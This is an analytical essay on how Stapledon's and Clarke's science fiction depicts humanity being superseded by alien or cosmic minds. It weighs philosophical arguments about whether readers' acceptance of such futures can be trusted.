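# Humanity Superseded by Alien Minds in Science Fiction, and Whether the Intuitions These Stories Produce Can Be Trusted

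## The question and the kinds of evidence that bear on it

Science fiction often depicts humanity being superseded. Humans die out, merge into something larger or lose their leading place, and another kind of mind carries on. A famous example is Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Childhood's End* (1953). According to the summary in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* (2013), near the end of the novel all human children change into a single bodiless mind, which leaves Earth to join a galactic "Overmind". The other humans die, Earth is destroyed, and one man who had stowed away on an alien ship returns soon enough to watch.

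Readers disagree about how to take the ending of Clarke's *Childhood's End*. Clarke wrote of "an end that repudiated optimism and pessimism alike", and the web essay *Childhood’s End: Human Nature and Utopia* (2016) quotes this line before asking whether the ending is happy, sad, both or neither. The novelist Jo Walton (2012) reports in *Wow! Wait, What?* that her husband has thought it a happy ending since he was twelve and that it has horrified her for just as long. Commenters on her article are also divided. One found it chilling to imagine watching his own children surrender their humanity. Another loves the ending and has never thought much of the idea that being human is the only worthwhile way to be. The critic Huntington (1974) argues in *The Unity of Childhood's End* that the book's achievement is to convey the exhilaration of progress while giving full weight to the sacrifice.

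The favourable half of this response is an instance of the acceptance intuition, the unargued sense that a future without humans, but with some other mind, would be all right or good. A reader who finishes the novel feeling reconciled to such a future has usually not weighed the arguments for and against it. The story produced the feeling, and he may or may not have good reason to keep it.

### Forms of supersession

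Supersession covers several different fates. In extinction, humanity dies out and leaves the universe to others who inherited nothing from it. In absorption, human minds join a larger mind and survive, if at all, only as parts of it. In transformation, the line of descent is unbroken, but at some point the descendants stop being human. Humanity may also survive intact while a more capable species makes the decisions that matter. *Childhood's End* has elements of all four. For most of the book, people live comfortably under the Overlords, aliens far more powerful than they are. Then the children change and merge, and everyone else dies. A reader who finds the ending acceptable may be accepting one of these fates while objecting to the others.

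How people feel about humanity being absorbed into something else depends a good deal on the details. James Davis Nicoll, one of Walton's commenters, compared humanity's potential to join the Overmind to the potential of the food in his oven to become part of him. Another commenter found Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, in which humanity also melts into something else, more comforting than Clarke's story because intact human personalities still meet one another inside a shared dream. Few people would feel the same about being digested as about sharing a dream with their friends, though both are forms of absorption.

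Stories about transformation raise the problem of what counts as "humanity". The philosophical paper *'Humanity'* argues that whether and how people ought to prevent human extinction often depends on what they take humanity to be, and that this depends on what they value about humans. Someone who cares about ancestry can say that the children in Clarke's novel continue the species, while someone who cares about individual people, with their attachments and projects, will say that it ended with the parents.

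"Extinction" is also ambiguous. According to *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres, 2025), "human extinction" has several meanings, and people who apply different ones can reach conflicting conclusions about which future would be best. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct from Being Extinct, which are roughly the process and the state of affairs afterwards. The acceptance intuition mostly concerns the latter. A reader can therefore hate everything about how the parents in Clarke's novel lose their children and still approve of the universe that results, without contradiction. When humans survive but are no longer dominant, acceptance is milder because it doesn't require approving of a universe without people.

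### Human-like minds and the inflation claim

Anthropomorphism means giving non-human things human feelings, motives or values. The most visible kind is physical. The Klingons of *Star Trek*, for example, could pass for people if not for the ridges on their foreheads. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, points to a less visible, mental kind. The novelist David Brin fills his books with wheeled creatures, five-sided crabs and stacks of rings that communicate by scent, yet their problems, conflicts and relationships strike readers as very human. Mental anthropomorphism is the kind that bears on supersession, and it is easy to miss because a strange enough body makes the author seem to have left humanity behind. Kracher also thinks storytellers can rarely avoid anthropomorphism altogether, since a plausible story usually needs some quasi-human features.

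The inflation claim is that human-like portrayals of aliens make the acceptance intuition stronger than it should be. Readers who welcome successors that love, grieve and wonder may be welcoming those traits, which the author took from human life. They might feel quite differently about a successor that had none of them.

That claim has a causal part and an evaluative part, and it needs both. The causal part is that making aliens more human-like raises readers' approval of them. The evaluative part is that this approval is higher than it should be, which is true only if the minds that might really succeed humanity lack the traits that earned it, or if those traits don't affect whether the future is good. If every species able to cross space turned out to love and grieve much as people do, and this were part of what makes a future worth having, human-like portrayals would still raise approval,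 but the approval would not be inflated.

Examples can also distort judgement in the other direction. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett suspects that many people in the effective altruism movement place little value on a future run by AI systems with their own goals because they have a stereotype in mind, the paperclip maximiser, an imagined machine that wants only more paperclips. His evidence includes an informal Twitter poll, which is weak support, but the distortion is possible whatever the poll shows. A reader who discards a human-like picture of the successor will replace it with another that may be just as misleading, so revulsion is no safer a baseline than approval.

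### Three questions that readers run together

People who praise a fictional successor may mean that it deserves moral concern, that what it would do with the future is valuable, or that this value justifies the loss of humanity. The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third.

A moral patient is a being whose welfare matters for its own sake, whether or not its aims are good. The standard example is a creature that can suffer, but such a creature can also want worthless things. If a species' only ambition were to cover the galaxy with portraits of its emperor, it would still be wrong to torture one of its members, but that would be no reason to hand the species the galaxy. Conversely, a machine with no feelings might look after many worlds of happy animals. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, separates whether a mind deserves moral concern from whether its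 aims are good in his test for a "good successor", a non-human mind to which it would be reasonable to hand over the future. Fiction makes the two hard to separate. Novelists win sympathy for an alien by letting readers share its pain or loneliness. Those feelings bear on whether the alien deserves concern, but sharing them also leaves readers with a kinder view of its plans.

Even if a successor deserves concern and would use the future well, it remains an open question whether its replacing humanity would be justified. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) sets out and defends an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who imagined aliens who are smarter and better than human beings and who conclude that the universe would be better off without humans. Williams thought that resisting them could make ethical sense. He compared humanity to a cultural or ethnic group that another group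 wants to dominate or assimilate. (Clarke's *Childhood's End* makes a similar comparison more than once, as Walton points out, likening the aliens' rule over Earth to British rule over India.) On Williams's account, loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that people already have, and they act on it whenever they give someone special consideration just for being human. He also denied that there is any standpoint outside all such attachments from which the aliens' universe could count as "simply better".

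Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist, replies that this loyalty is a prejudice like racism or sexism. Williams had said that humanism works differently in practice. Racists and sexists either discriminate without giving reasons or offer rationalisations, such as supposed differences in intelligence, whereas people openly treat "it's a human being" as a reason that needs no support. Savulescu answers that this difference is accidental, and that a racist could treat race as a reason in the same way. Grau agrees that the difference is accidental but thinks this does little to weaken Williams's argument, because a contingent fact about people can still be a deep one. He concludes only that being human can count among moral considerations, and does not try to settle when it counts or how much.

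The two sides can agree on everything about the aliens, including that they are wiser and kinder than people, and still disagree about whether to resist them, because one side considers attachment to one's own species a reason to resist and the other considers it a bias. Even a completely accurate description of the aliens will not settle that disagreement.

### Reliable intuitions and the evidence about them

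An intuition about an imagined case is a reliable guide to a real one when it responds to features that the real case would share. *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, an essay on the use of intuitions in philosophy, gives some comparisons. A chess grandmaster's feeling that a position favours white is strong evidence, and a beginner's is weak evidence, because wins and losses have corrected the grandmaster's feeling over many games. The oddness of quantum mechanics is weak evidence against the theory, because people formed their physical intuitions on medium-sized objects and the theory describes very small ones.

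A reader who approves of an alien successor is likewise responding to something in the text, which may be the alien's curiosity, its patience, or the elegiac tone in which the narrator describes the end of the Earth. Approval of the curiosity carries over to real successors if they would be curious too, but approval that comes from the tone does not, since a real extinction has no narrator. Readers also lack the feedback that trains a grandmaster, because none of them has approved of a supersession, watched one happen and learned whether the approval was sound.

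This test may not apply to part of the acceptance intuition. The same essay argues that some intuitions predict no empirical fact and only express what a person finds compelling, as when someone says that a contradiction cannot be true. Asking how reliable such an intuition is would be a category error. (Moral realists can't use this exemption so freely, because they believe there are moral truths, and so for them even a bare expression of value amounts to a prediction of the moral truth.) Walton's commenter, who thinks more than one way of being is worth having, seems to be expressing a conviction of this sort, and no discovery about aliens would refute it. But the conviction is weak, because it leaves open whether the Overmind, or anything else that might replace humanity, is one of those other ways. To judge that, readers have to predict what the successor would be like, or what they would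 think of it after years of reflection. The inflation claim is about these predictions, which can be wrong.

The stories themselves are evidence of what their authors invite readers to approve. Novels are better evidence of this than the short examples common in philosophy papers. Kracher repeats the philosopher Mary Midgley's complaint that her colleagues say they can imagine some strange tribe without actually imagining it. A novelist has to imagine the aliens in detail, so critics can check what the aliens want, what they do to get it and what the author doesn't show. The stories are much weaker evidence of how readers in general respond, and people who comment under an article about a favourite novel are hardly a representative sample. A story can also be good without its moral being sound. Kracher warns that an exciting, well-made tale can carry the message that people should kill aliens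 wherever they find them.

Philosophical argument shows what follows from approving of humanity's replacement. It can test whether a reader who accepts Clarke's ending must also accept a colder one, or whether sympathy for a being is any reason to let it take over. These arguments need premises about what the successors are like, which must come from other sources.

Experiments show what influences people's judgments. A psychologist can give two groups the same story, change only how human the alien's mind is, and compare the answers. Such experiments are hard to design well. *Revisiting External Validity* examines psychologists' use of trolley problems, philosophical cases in which someone can sacrifice one person to save several from a runaway trolley. Its four studies show that variants of the problem usually differ in several ways at once, so a difference in the answers has no single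 explanation. They also show that the cases often lack psychological realism, so the answers may not carry over to life outside the laboratory. Stories about aliens are open to both faults. Even a flawless experiment would establish only the causal part of the inflation claim, because showing that human-likeness influences people's judgments does not show whether it should.

Biology bears on what real aliens might be like, and therefore on whether they would share the traits that readers warm to. Kracher borrows a parable from the architect Adolf Loos, in which a professor shows a saddler his design for a saddle and boasts of his imagination. The saddler replies that he would be just as imaginative if he knew as little about horses, riding and leather. Inventing a plausible alien likewise requires knowledge of evolution. C. S. Lewis, in *Out of the Silent Planet* (1938), described Martians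 who have no more offspring than they can feed and feel no pressure to overuse the resources of their dying planet. Kracher objects that natural selection works only where creatures produce more offspring than replacement requires, so it could hardly have produced these Martians. He admires the novel as a story but rejects it as a moral parable. Biologists find it easier to rule out a particular alien like this than to say what a real one would be. On the constraints that R. F. Fox proposes for the origin of life, Kracher expects aliens very much like humans, while on Stephen Jay Gould's view anything beyond bacteria would be exceedingly rare and no one could say what it would look like.

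## Stapledon's novels: humanity as one stage in a cosmic mind

Before Clarke, the English writer and philosopher Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) wrote two novels in which humanity gives way to larger minds. *Last and First Men* (Stapledon, 1930) follows humankind through eighteen species and some two billion years to its extinction on Neptune. *Star Maker* (Stapledon, 1937) follows the whole cosmos and covers those two billion years in about a page. According to the science writer David Darling, Clarke recalled that the first book had an "overwhelming impact" on him.

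The MIT Press Reader's *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* traces both novels to a September night in 1915, when Stapledon was serving with a convoy attached to a French infantry division. He lay down in the open to look at the sky, and after the distant guns fell silent he tried to grasp the depth of the field of stars in space, in time and morally. Other novelists have taken the books seriously. Brian Aldiss praised their "chill but intoxicating" atmosphere (quoted in Philmus 1984, *Undertaking Stapledon*). Stanisław Lem wrote an essay on each book, with twenty pages in English on the first and eight on the second, according to the index in Science Fiction Studies' *Stanislaw Lem*.

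### Eighteen human species

The narrator of *Last and First Men* belongs to the last of the eighteen human species and dictates the book across time to a man of Einstein's day, who thinks he is inventing it. The narrator calls the book's readers and all their ancestors the "First Men" and describes them as "but superficially human". After a series of European wars, an Americanised world state forms and then collapses. A later civilisation in Patagonia ends in catastrophe, and the few survivors eventually give rise to the Second Men, who are saner and more generous. The Third Men excel at reshaping living things. They breed enormous brains, the Fourth Men, which in turn design the Fifth Men to be, in essentials, "a normal human organism". When the moon threatens to fall, humanity moves to Venus, where one species grows wings. The swelling sun later forces it to move to Neptune, where humans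 revert to animal life for ages before intelligence evolves again.

When the narrator reaches the Fifth Men, he no longer tries to explain everything they want. In a chapter that HiLobrow's *Last and First Men (4)* (2026) reprints, he says that the Fifth Men's ideals are as far beyond his readers as his readers' ideals are beyond apes.

The literary scholar Canavan (2016) points out in *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration* that none of these humanities has a better claim than the others to the whole history. That is true of the plot, but the narrator calls them all "Man", which makes them seem like a single hero. A reader who would hesitate to count a winged creature on Venus as one of his own kind still follows it as that hero's latest form. Supersession happens more than a dozen times in the book, nearly always as transformation, and the shared name makes each change feel like part of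 one life.

### The war with Mars and the natives of Venus

Stapledon's Martians have a group mind that nobody should want as a successor. Each Martian is a cloudlet, a drifting swarm of microscopic units that communicate by radio and can pack themselves into a jelly strong enough to flatten a city. In a public emergency, every cloudlet finds itself the mind of the whole race, sensing through many bodies at once. The narrator thinks this brought the Martians no closer to a cosmic mind, because the common mind only pools what the cloudlets already know and want, and so never rises above them. It came to power in a crisis that demanded military discipline, and it remains "at heart a military mind". The Martians are nearly identical in character. They hardly hate or love one another, and each regards his fellows as instruments of the race.

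The Martians' cruelty goes back to a time when one Martian race exterminated all the others, then eased its bad conscience by deciding that an organism's worth depends on how complex and unified its radiation is. When the Martians reach Earth in search of water, vegetation and diamonds (they hold rigid crystals sacred), they find two-legged animals that die when pulled to pieces and have no direct sense of radiation. They conclude that these animals are unconscious and that the planet's real intelligence must be its wireless transmitters, which they take for a lowly form of life that has somehow gained control of the bipeds. The Second Men make a similar mistake and take the Martian clouds for a freak of nature or a swarm of bacteria.

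The invasions recur for more than fifty thousand years. Humans repel the early ones, but each time scattered units from the dead Martians infect human lungs, and the crippled generations choose suicide so that the young can rebuild. Human envoys try to negotiate, but the Martians ignore them or kill them like cattle. The war ends in a chapter titled "The Ruin of Two Worlds".

When humans colonize Venus, they wipe out its native life, including intelligent beings in its ocean, in the course of making the planet habitable, as David Darling recounts. Near the end of the book, Stapledon's narrator includes the Venerians, "murdered for man's sake", in a list of beings who suffered and never found any consolation. Here humanity is the alien mind that takes another people's world, and it goes on to produce the nobler species whose end the reader will mourn. The narrator condemns the murder and admires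 the history that it made possible. Readers who find that history moving are in the position of anyone who admires a successor and has only heard about the predecessors.

### The last speech on Neptune

The Last Men are telepathic, live for many thousands of years, and on rare occasions unite in a single racial mind. Unlike the Martian version, this one understands more than its members do. According to EBSCO's *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, they want the human race in all times and places to become conscious of itself as a whole. They also hope that humanity might become the seed of a "world-soul" that wakes before the stars go out. Then a nearby star turns violet and begins to burn itself out. The disorder spreads from star to star. Astronomers calculate that within about thirty thousand years it will reach the sun and kill everything near it, and Neptune cannot move away fast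 enough to escape.

After some inward turmoil, the Last Men come to see the whole history of man as a finished work of art, which they admire for its sudden end as well as its promise. They set themselves two tasks: to know and love every past human mind they can enter, and to scatter artificial spores among the stars in the hope that some will take root and evolve towards "the essentials of human nature". They dislike the second task because they are artists and philosophers who would be content to contemplate their fate. To find the energy to manufacture the spores, they have to study their primitive ancestors, who still fought death as though it mattered. Stapledon thus presents acceptance as an achievement that, on its own, would have left the Last Men idle.

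In the epilogue, set some twenty thousand years later, even the acceptance is gone. Radiation has damaged their brains. The racial mind has gone, envy and murder have returned, and two nations are arming against the world government. The narrator can no longer recall what was so beautiful about tragedy, and now sees humanity "roasted alive like a trapped mouse, for the entertainment of a lunatic".

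Stapledon ends the novel with a speech by the youngest of the Last Men, who tells his companions that the stars are great and man is of no account to them, yet man is greater than they are because he has achieved something and they have not. Murray Ewing's *Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon* (2022) compares the speech with the work of H. P. Lovecraft, the horror writer whose universe is indifferent to people. Ewing thinks the speech's first sentence could be Lovecraft's, but that the book as a whole is cosmic without being cosmic horror. The young man then asks whether human agony really makes the universe more beautiful, or whether the universe is beautiful at all. He doesn't know, but he is sure that "It is very good to have been man."

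Canavan finds the swing from despair to calm too sudden, "more like denial than proper psychological acceptance". Canavan has a point about the pace, but the young man claims too little to make the ending a happy one. He relies on an idea that runs through the book, that past events have "eternal being" and nothing later can undo them, so an achievement remains part of reality after everyone who remembers it is dead. Someone could believe this and still regard extinction as a disaster. The idea also doesn't require a successor to humanity. The spores have barely left Neptune, no other mind takes over, and the comfort comes entirely from what humans have already been.

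### From single worlds to a cosmic mind

The larger minds appear in *Star Maker*. An Englishman, unhappy after trouble at home, sits on a hill above his suburb and finds himself travelling bodiless among the stars. He first visits a planet whose people resemble humans but know the world mainly through taste and smell. One of them joins him, followed by companions from many other worlds. Their minds merge, and each new member helps the group understand stranger kinds of life, among them intelligent flocks of birds, living ships and plant people.

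Most of the worlds they visit fail at about the point Europe had reached in the 1930s. In a glossary he cut before publication (quoted by Canavan), Stapledon described this crisis as the struggle to pass from an individualistic order to one planned for world community. A world that survives it may "awaken", so that its inhabitants remain separate persons but also share a single mind through telepathy. Awakened worlds later form systems of worlds that are themselves persons. After a long age of war, these systems join in a galactic society, which sets out to increase the number of minded worlds at least ten thousandfold because it believes a richer mind needs more varied members. The galaxies then seek one another out. When little more than half the population of many million galaxies has joined, a cosmical mind wakes for what is, by its own standards, an instant. By then, the Englishman's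 "I" has become the "I" of that mind.

Humanity plays almost no part in building the cosmic mind, and the narrator is the only human who helps. The travellers see the Martian war, Venus, Neptune and the final fire pass in moments, and the narrator calls the whole story "an unimportant, a seemingly barren and negligible effort". Canavan notes that the narrator never mentions the spores, and that life arises elsewhere in the galaxy both before and after humans. Humanity is a stage in the sense that many species go through something like its history, but the cosmic mind does not grow out of humanity.

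The finest of the early minds belongs to the Symbiotics, a partnership of fishlike and spiderlike species in a small cluster outside the main galaxy. When they find worlds at roughly the human level, they stay hidden so as not to damage the inhabitants' independence of mind, though they sometimes give secret telepathic help in a crisis. They reveal themselves only when a world has built its own utopia. They preserve peoples who can advance no further "as we preserve wild animals in national parks", but they do not take their planets.

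### Worlds that choose destruction

Other awakened worlds go mad. Their inhabitants are cleverer than humans and more devoted to one another, but they come to believe they must spread their culture through the galaxy by force. The travellers admit that they were at first prejudiced in favour of such invaders, because they had come to value the growth of mind above everything. They changed sides as they watched barbarous natives, many no more advanced than *Homo sapiens*, fight for their homes. The natives were stupid and superstitious but had kept a rough wisdom that the invaders had lost. The struggle looked to the narrator like "an armed religious maniac" attacking "an untamed but promising urchin".

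In "A Crisis in Galactic History" the mad empires reach a few worlds that are wiser than any the travellers have yet met. These worlds know they could win a war, and others desperately appeal to them for help, but they refuse to fight because they believe that remaking themselves for war would destroy what is best in them more surely than an enemy could. Their pacifism still does harm. The first of these worlds to face invasion welcomes the newcomers, makes room for their planets, and then secretly hypnotises the invaders until their common mind falls apart. The broken individuals cannot recover, and their hosts segregate them until they die out.

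After several such defeats, the empires order their fleets to avoid all telepathic contact and to blow up the suns of these worlds from a distance. The fleets destroy three systems this way, and none of the inhabitants considers resisting. Stapledon sums up their attitude in a short speech: "It is better to be destroyed than to triumph in slaying the spirit." They die joyfully, "praising the Star Maker". The travellers, who are present in their minds, partly share this joy until the physical pain drives them out.

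The Symbiotics watch this happen. After the second system dies, they know they can prevent a third murder, but they wait for it to happen so that they can understand the madness better. They feel regret, as people do for a good tennis player who sprains an ankle in the first round. The narrator at first finds this "less angelic than inhuman", then learns to see it as they do, from the point of view of the cosmos. The Symbiotics act only after the third murder, by waking the buried sanity of individuals throughout the empires. Most of the worlds they cure collapse into chaos or kill themselves from guilt.

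The episode is the novels' purest case of accepted annihilation, but Stapledon makes it easier to accept by having everyone who dies agree to it. A real population would include people who wanted to live, and Stapledon avoids writing about them by giving the victims a shared mind. Their agreement also doesn't help the other worlds, whose appeals they turned down.

### The Star Maker

When the cosmical mind meets its maker, it expects to be loved, having imagined itself as a bride. Instead, the maker resembles an artist looking over a finished work, pleased with parts of it, aware of its flaws, and already eager to begin another. The mind protests that the creature, who can love, is nobler than the creator. Then it feels ashamed of the protest and is filled with "a strange peace and a strange joy".

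In a further vision, the mind sees the Star Maker produce a long series of universes, clumsily at first and then with growing skill. In the last and greatest of them, a few highly developed beings suffer without any insight that would make the suffering bearable. The narrator revolts and wants to go home and stand beside his "own half animal kind" against a tyrant whose thoughts are tortured worlds. An overwhelming light crushes his revolt, and he sees the eternal spirit examine every life with full understanding and even sympathy. But, he says, "Love was not absolute; contemplation was." He worships the spirit even though there is "cruel delight" in its contemplation of horrors.

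Canavan thinks this meeting consoles no one. The narrator has searched planet, galaxy and cosmos for something that would justify all the misery, and he finally finds "icy contemplation" and another round of creation and destruction. Canavan compares the narrator's adoration to the kind that one of Lovecraft's monsters might compel. He concludes that the book is "fundamentally depressive", because each larger system only moves the problem of death further off, and he cites Stapledon's later fiction as evidence that Stapledon wasn't satisfied either. In *Darkness and the Light* (1942), scientists discover that the universe is like a snowflake that brawling giants may tread into slush at any moment.

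The text supports most of this. It gives less support to the word "indifference" in its usual sense, since the Star Maker misses nothing and feels everything. A being that simply failed to notice human pain might become kinder if it learned more, and this one has nothing left to learn. For anyone inclined to assume that a sufficiently advanced mind would also be benevolent, *Star Maker* is an odd book to have as a favourite. (C. S. Lewis, who attacked Stapledon's outlook, could hardly complain that he had hidden the cruelty.)

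### Strange bodies and familiar values

Stapledon's aliens are famous for their variety, and on the outside they deserve it. What they care about varies much less.

| Beings | What is strange about them | What remains human |
|---|---|---|
| Martians | Bodies made of drifting units, radio senses, a mind that is sometimes one and sometimes many | Curiosity, fear, guilt, religious zeal, self-deception |
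| Last Men | Telepathy, several sub-sexes, entry into past minds | Grief, humour, loyalty, devotion to ancestors |
| Symbiotics | Fishlike and spiderlike partners in permanent mental contact | Companionship, scientific interest, tact towards the weak |
| Galactic society | Persons composed of many worlds | Friendships, quarrels, rival parties, attachments with "an almost sexual flavour" |
| Star Maker | Creates universes and sees all time at once | An artist's restlessness and critical eye |

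Stapledon describes the Martian mind as "different, yet at bottom identical", meaning that it too is concerned with keeping life going and using its powers. Like people, the minds he wants readers to admire also love particular individuals, wonder about the universe, value differences among themselves and worship something greater than they are. The Martians fall short in all of these except worship, which they direct at crystals and their own race. So Stapledon judges group minds by standards his readers already hold.

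He seems to have believed that such standards were more than human. In *Star Maker* the narrator says that the most heartening discovery of his journey was the "kinship and mutual intelligibility of the most alien beings" in their spiritual life. However odd their minds, they learned to meet fate with joy, as he was trying to do. But a few lines earlier he mentions creatures whose perception, memory and desire belong to an entirely different order, and he says he can tell readers nothing about their minds except this kinship. Canavan likewise notices that the narrator remains recognisably human after absorbing countless alien minds, and never becomes frightening or unable to talk to his readers.

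This is consistent with the inflation claim but does not prove it. Readers who approve of Stapledon's successors are approving of minds to which he gave love, curiosity, community and reverence, and nothing in either book shows that a real successor would have them. The Last Men's narrator makes this dependence on familiar traits explicit when he reasons that, if the cosmos ever wakes fully, the mind that brings this about will be far greater than the Last Men but "not wholly unlike ourselves".

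### How the losses become bearable

The novels' scale does much to reconcile the reader to humanity's replacement, as do the successors' values. The narrator of *Last and First Men* compares his method to flying over a continent, seeing its broad features but none of its inhabitants, and occasionally descending to speak to someone. In practice he rarely focuses on individuals. In his account of the Martian war, he gives half a sentence to humans being "masticated into pulp", and he picks out one woman, the mayor of a town being evacuated, because she is wearing a diamond that the invaders want. In *Star Maker*, the people on the doomed worlds appear as types, such as lovers and scientists, and none of them has a name. Stapledon admitted in his preface that the book was "remarkably bad" by the standards of the novel, and was in fact "no novel at all". Readers would find the destruction of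 those worlds much harder to accept in a conventional novel about one family living on one of them.

Tone matters as much. Both narrators look back on events from a great distance and describe slaughter as calmly as they describe astronomy. The epilogue on Neptune shows how much the effect depends on this calm. The narrator has lost his composure there, and although the facts are the ones he had earlier called superb, the extinction now seems "merely hideous" to him.

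In a note at the end of *Star Maker*, Stapledon wrote that "A living man is worth more than a lifeless galaxy", and that vast spaces matter only because they leave room for richer and more varied minds. But his stories make individual deaths seem small by setting them beside galaxies, and a reader can come away with that impression without reading the note.

### New values, taught or urged

Stapledon was open about wanting to change his readers. In the preface to *Last and First Men*, he warns them that "many of our most cherished ideals would seem puerile to more developed minds", and says the purpose of such fiction is "to mould our hearts to entertain new values". In the preface to *Star Maker*, he hopes to look at human affairs with as little human prejudice as possible. Changing readers in this way counts as moral learning, rather than persuasion, only if they get something they can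 judge for themselves.

Readers can learn something from the Martian chapters of *Last and First Men*. The Martians deny that humans are conscious because humans lack a trait that Martians happen to have, and they made the same trait their measure of worth to excuse an old crime. A reader can see what is wrong with this reasoning and then ask whether people reason the same way about animals or foreigners. This lesson would survive a retelling in plain prose. It shows that a very strange creature may be a moral patient, but it gives no reason to trust such a creature with the future.

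The comparison between readers and apes implies that the ideals of the Fifth Men are beyond a reader's understanding. If so, the reader has to trust that they are ideals and not obsessions. *Star Maker* contains a good argument against such trust. The mad worlds seem to themselves "superbly sane", and the travellers, who have by then shared many minds, are for a time desperately unsure which side is right.

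Both books also try to persuade the reader to accept fate. The Last Men call this acceptance the spirit's highest achievement, which implies that anyone who rejects it has a less developed spirit. When they begin to doubt it themselves, they have suffered brain damage, so a reader who sides with the trapped mouse is agreeing with the sick. Stapledon treats the objection fairly only once, when he lets the sick narrator wonder whether his people ever "really were more enlightened". The critic Charles Elkins, whom Canavan discusses, thinks that *Star Maker* aims to overcome the reader's scepticism and convince him that playing a part in the cosmic drama has been worthwhile. Canavan replies that Stapledon most wanted to convince himself.

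It is also doubtful how new the values are. The preface defines a true myth as one that expresses the highest admirations possible within its culture, so such a myth can hardly go far outside them. The first chapter of *Last and First Men* credits honest thinking to Socrates, love to Jesus, and the admiration of fate to Greek tragedy, Hebrew law and Indian resignation. According to the narrator, the conflict between admiring fate and defending life troubled humanity from the beginning. Later species inherit this conflict and handle it better. The Last Men, who influence past minds, say they can introduce new values only by "arranging familiar matter so that it may gain a new significance". This is also a fair description of Stapledon's own method. His readers mostly meet values they already have, in a different order of importance, whereas the critic Elana Gomel holds that meeting aliens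 should change our values.

### Endorsement or reconciliation

Humanity does not have to die out in either novel for something better to exist. Humans die out because stars fail, and the larger minds arise elsewhere and would have arisen even if humanity had survived. When a more powerful species does push another aside, as the Martians and the mad empires do, Stapledon's narrators side with the victims. They call the killing on Venus murder even though it benefited humans. Neither book has an exact counterpart to Bernard Williams's aliens, who are better than people and wish to replace them. The closest are the mad worlds, whose inhabitants are only convinced that they are better.

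*Star Maker* ends with the narrator back on the hill, looking for the lit window of his house. He calls the small community of his marriage "the solid ground of existence". Europe is preparing for war, and he finds it strange that in the cold light of the stars the human struggle "does not lose but gains significance". In the preface, Stapledon calls the spiritual attitude he recommends "a mere sham and a snare" if it doesn't also produce a will to serve humanity. Canavan reads the ending as closer to depression than to hope, but even on his reading the narrator has not sided with the successors. In Stapledon's papers, Canavan found early notes, probably from 1932 to 1934, for a book about the future. Their last page is blank except for the heading "How [to] face it all?", a question about reconciliation.

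Outside the novels, Stapledon sometimes went further. In notes for a speech in March 1934, he said that we should not grieve if life in the universe must end, and that he wanted the cosmic drama to be enjoyed and completed "by some one: God? Man? Another?" This is close to the simplest form of the acceptance intuition, and it leaves open who the survivor would be. In lecture notes from the late 1940s, he wrote that he was loyal to man only because man was the best thing he knew: "If Martians arrive, and prove better than Man, I put them first." Putting Martians first is not the same as letting them clear the planet of humans, and he does not say how they would prove themselves better. The Martians in his own fiction would have failed, since they could not love anyone in particular and never questioned their own ideals.

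## Clarke's Childhood's End: humanity's children absorbed by an alien mind

In *Childhood's End*, a greater mind called the Overmind takes humanity's children while their parents watch. Stapledon's Last Men, by contrast, die without a successor, and his galactic minds develop without human help. In Clarke's novel, the Overmind's servants, the Overlords, arrive first and govern the Earth for roughly a century before they hand the children over. Readers know the Overlords for most of the book before they hear of the Overmind.

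### The Overlords' rule

The United States and the Soviet Union are about to launch rival moon rockets when huge ships appear over the world's capitals. Karellen, the Overlord in charge, speaks only to Stormgren, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, and stays hidden behind a screen. He ends war and poverty with very little violence. To stop bullfighting, the Overlords make the spectators feel the bull's pain. Stormgren sometimes suspects that he is betraying his own people, but he grows fond of Karellen. As Karellen's first human friend, he hopes the Overlord will one day visit his grave.

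The Overlords wait fifty years to show themselves because they have horns, leathery wings and barbed tails. Karellen walks out of his ship with a trusting human child on each arm. By then people are too prosperous and too used to his rule to panic, and the reader learns that judging these aliens by their looks was a mistake. That lesson is right about Karellen, but it also prepares readers to distrust their own alarm later, when an alien mind absorbs humanity's children.

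The peace is dull. David Samuelson's *Childhood's End: A Median Stage of Adolescence?* (1973) describes the mood of this Golden Age as mild anxiety, resentment and lethargy. Some people set up New Athens, an island colony meant to revive the arts, but the colonists don't believe that what they make has any real value. Huntington sees Clarke's own uncertainty about the colony in a small joke. Jean Greggson, who has always dialled a central kitchen and received her meal five minutes later, wonders whether she will be able to stand cooking. The joke mocks both the pampered future and the people who play at escaping from it.

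Huntington connects this boredom with Clarke's *The City and the Stars* (1956), where the city of Diaspar satisfies every wish of its immortal inhabitants. The machine that runs the city works perfectly and oppresses nobody. Clarke still calls the inhabitants sick and cowardly, because perfect technology has left them no use for the curiosity that built it. If all technical progress ends this way, humanity in *Childhood's End* has little left to lose when the Overmind takes its children.

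The Overlords, however, do much to cause this boredom. Karellen closes space to human travellers, announcing that "the Stars are not for Man", and later admits that he came to stop research into psychic powers. Nobody finds out what a peaceful humanity would have done with its freedom. A reader who takes comfort in the idea that humanity had run its course is relying on a condition the Overlords imposed.

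### The change in the children

Jean and George Greggson live in New Athens with a young son, Jeff, and a baby daughter. Jeff starts to dream of distant planets, and the dreams are accurate. George, worried, tells the Overlord Rashaverak that he thinks there must be a rational explanation. Rashaverak agrees, and advises him to enjoy his children while he can, since they will not be his for long.

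The change spreads from one child to the others, which Karellen compares to crystals forming around the first nucleus in a saturated solution. Adults are immune. Karellen then tells the world that the Overlords have been waiting for this change, and that the children will become a single being their parents will never understand or be able to speak to. He adds that the parents will be right not to think of their children as human.

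The Overlords move the children to a continent of their own. Years later Karellen, the character readers have most reason to like, shows Jan Rodricks, the stowaway, a recording of them. They dance in patterns, their faces empty. Karellen plainly answers the question of whether the children survive when he warns Jan not to look for individuals, since each child now has no more identity than a cell in a body. At one point every plant and animal around them vanishes. Karellen guesses that other minds, even very simple ones, disturbed them.

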